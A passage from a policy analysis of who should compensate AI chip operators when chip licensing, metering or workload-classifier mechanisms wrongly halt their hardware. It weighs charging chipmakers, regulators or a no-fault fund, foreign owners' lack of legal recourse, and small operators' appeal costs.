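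| Fund paid for by licence fees | Small operators, if the fees are fair | Its contributors have little reason to reduce errors |

The argument for charging whoever controls the error rate is that this party can reduce it. The chipmaker can test its meters, the regulator can correct its register, and whoever sets a classifier's threshold can raise it. An operator can do little except keep spare licences and report changes of address. The operator should bear the loss if it ignored a renewal warning, but not if a detector misclassified its forecast.

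Responsibility is sometimes shared. In Petrie's firmware proposal, the regulator signs licences and the chipmaker delivers them, so each might blame the other for a licence that never arrived. An operator should be able to claim full compensation from either, leaving them to divide the cost.

Another argument for charging chipmakers is that security features could increase their export sales. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) recommends that the government exempt chips with built-in security and governance features from new export restrictions. Burga's version would have cut the number of H100s that one firm in certain countries could receive without an export licence from 1,700 a year to 200, unless the chips were certified as secure. He values 1,700 H100s at $42.5 million, so certification would be worth up to $37.5 million a year in sales to each such customer.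 A 1% levy on those sales would raise $375,000, enough to cover five idle days at the weather centre. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule Burga wanted to amend, but a later rule could offer the same exemption.

The main argument against making the regulator pay is that it would become timid. Suppose it had to pay $1,315 for each false alarm, the value of using four H100s for five days. In the earlier example, the classifier raised about 31 false alarms for each correct one, so the regulator would pay about $41,000 for every violation it caught. If the false-positive rate fell from 3.06% to 0.1%, it would pay about $1,300 per violation.

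A regulator would probably pay $41,000 to stop somebody training a dangerous model, but not to catch a laboratory that had slightly exceeded its usage allowance, and its hesitation over the laboratory would be an improvement. The harder problem is that the regulator could become too cautious overall, because it would pay for every false stop while the public benefited from every correct one. Fear of public blame pushes it to stop too many chips instead. Nobody has measured which pressure would be stronger.

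The source of the money also affects officials' incentives. Federal Tort Claims Act awards above $2,500 normally come from a general government fund, not the agency's budget. Officials whose agency doesn't pay have less reason to hesitate, but also less reason to fix a bad detector. One compromise would be to pay for routine errors from the regulator's own budget and for emergency stops from general taxation, so that a regulator acting on a credible report of a stolen model would not have to consider its finances first. Compensating operators for wrongful emergency stops would still matter, because their loss is the same.

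Insurance would suit random faults better than widespread ones. If a licensing failure stopped a million H100s, their owners would lose about $66 million a day in rental value, and every policyholder would claim at once. Insurers often exclude or cap such losses.

A fund could compensate operators without deciding who was at fault. The United States has run one for vaccine injuries since 1988, financed by a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A chip fund would have to set its fee more carefully, because a misfire on one chip can stall a job that uses all of an operator's chips. The table uses the earlier assumption that each chip has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misfiring each day, and the further assumption that each misfire stops all of the operator's chips for one day.

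| Operator | Misfires a year | Cost of each | Expected loss a year | Expected loss per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 0.23 | $4,200 | $980 | $15 |
| Weather centre | 3.7 | $66,000 | $240,000 | $240 |
| Company | 18 | $329,000 | $6 million | $1,200 |

If these three shared the cost equally per chip, each would pay about $1,030 per chip a year. The hospital group would pay roughly $66,000 to insure against an expected loss of $980, and most of that money would subsidise the company. The fund should either charge more per chip for larger systems or limit what it pays for each misfire. A limit would also encourage the company to remove a faulty chip and restart quickly, which could reduce a day's loss to an hour's.

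### When the owner is in another country

A foreign owner would have even less protection. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country, and in 2004 the Supreme Court applied this to injuries suffered abroad even if officials planned the act in the United States. A hospital in Singapore whose chips stopped because of an error in Washington would probably have no claim under the Act. Singapore's courts would probably regard the refusal to sign a licence as an act of government and decline to hear a case against the United States. The chipmaker might be easier to sue, but its contract could require disputes to be resolved in California, and it would argue that it had obeyed American law.

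Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, shares Ansari's doubt that other countries would accept one government controlling the off-switch. Compensation could make buyers more tolerant of ordinary errors, but it would not remove that objection, because a government that feared losing its chips in a dispute would not be satisfied with their rental value.

Money would have to be available outside the United States for this to work. The chipmaker could deposit a sum with a bank in the buyer's country as a condition of sale, and the review panel could order payments from it. Alternatively, the operator's own government could pay first and recover the money from the country that held the licensing key.

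A treaty on damage from space objects offers a precedent for claims between governments. It makes the launching state liable for damage on the ground without proof of fault, and the victim's government can claim on the victim's behalf. After a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million. A hospital whose chips were wrongly shut down should not have to wait three years for half its claim, so its own government should compensate it first and then seek repayment from the government responsible.

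### Operators that cannot afford spares or an appeal

Small operators have the smallest safety margin because a spare server is a larger expense relative to their size. AI chips often come in servers of eight, so one spare server would add 12.5% to the hospital group's 64 chips but only 0.16% to the company's 5,000. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a one-year contract price of $2.35 an hour per H100 for March 2026. At that price, eight spare H100s would cost about $165,000 a year. The spares would help if a meter broke, but a classifier that flagged the hospital group's program on one server would probably flag it on another.

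Renting chips only in an emergency is cheaper if any are available. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand chips of every type had sold out in early 2026. Large customers can reserve capacity long in advance, but a small laboratory with a stopped server might be unable to rent replacements at any price. If it had rented the 64 stopped chips on a one-year contract at $2.35 per chip-hour, it could also still owe about $3,600 a day for machines it couldn't use.

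An appeal does not cost proportionally less for a smaller operator. Suppose that an appeal takes 100 hours of work by engineers and lawyers at $200 an hour, or $20,000. That is 95% of the rental value of the hospital group's five idle days, but only about 1% of the company's. If the hospital group had a 70% chance of winning and could recover only the rental value, it could expect to recover about $14,700, less than the appeal would cost. It would do better to drop the case, and the faulty detector would not be corrected.

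The regulator should pay an operator's reasonable costs when the operator wins an appeal, as platforms pay most of the fees in European disputes over social media. American law lets some organisations recover legal fees from the federal government, but it generally excludes those with more than 500 employees, which would rule out most hospital groups. The appeal form should be simple enough for an engineer to complete without a lawyer.

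Timing may matter as much as the amount. A start-up with one server could fail while waiting six months for a fair payment. The panel could order a standard payment for idle chips within a week of its ruling and let the operator claim further losses later. The hospital group would then receive about $21,000 for its five days, plus its costs, while it gathered evidence of overtime, cancelled appointments and other harm.
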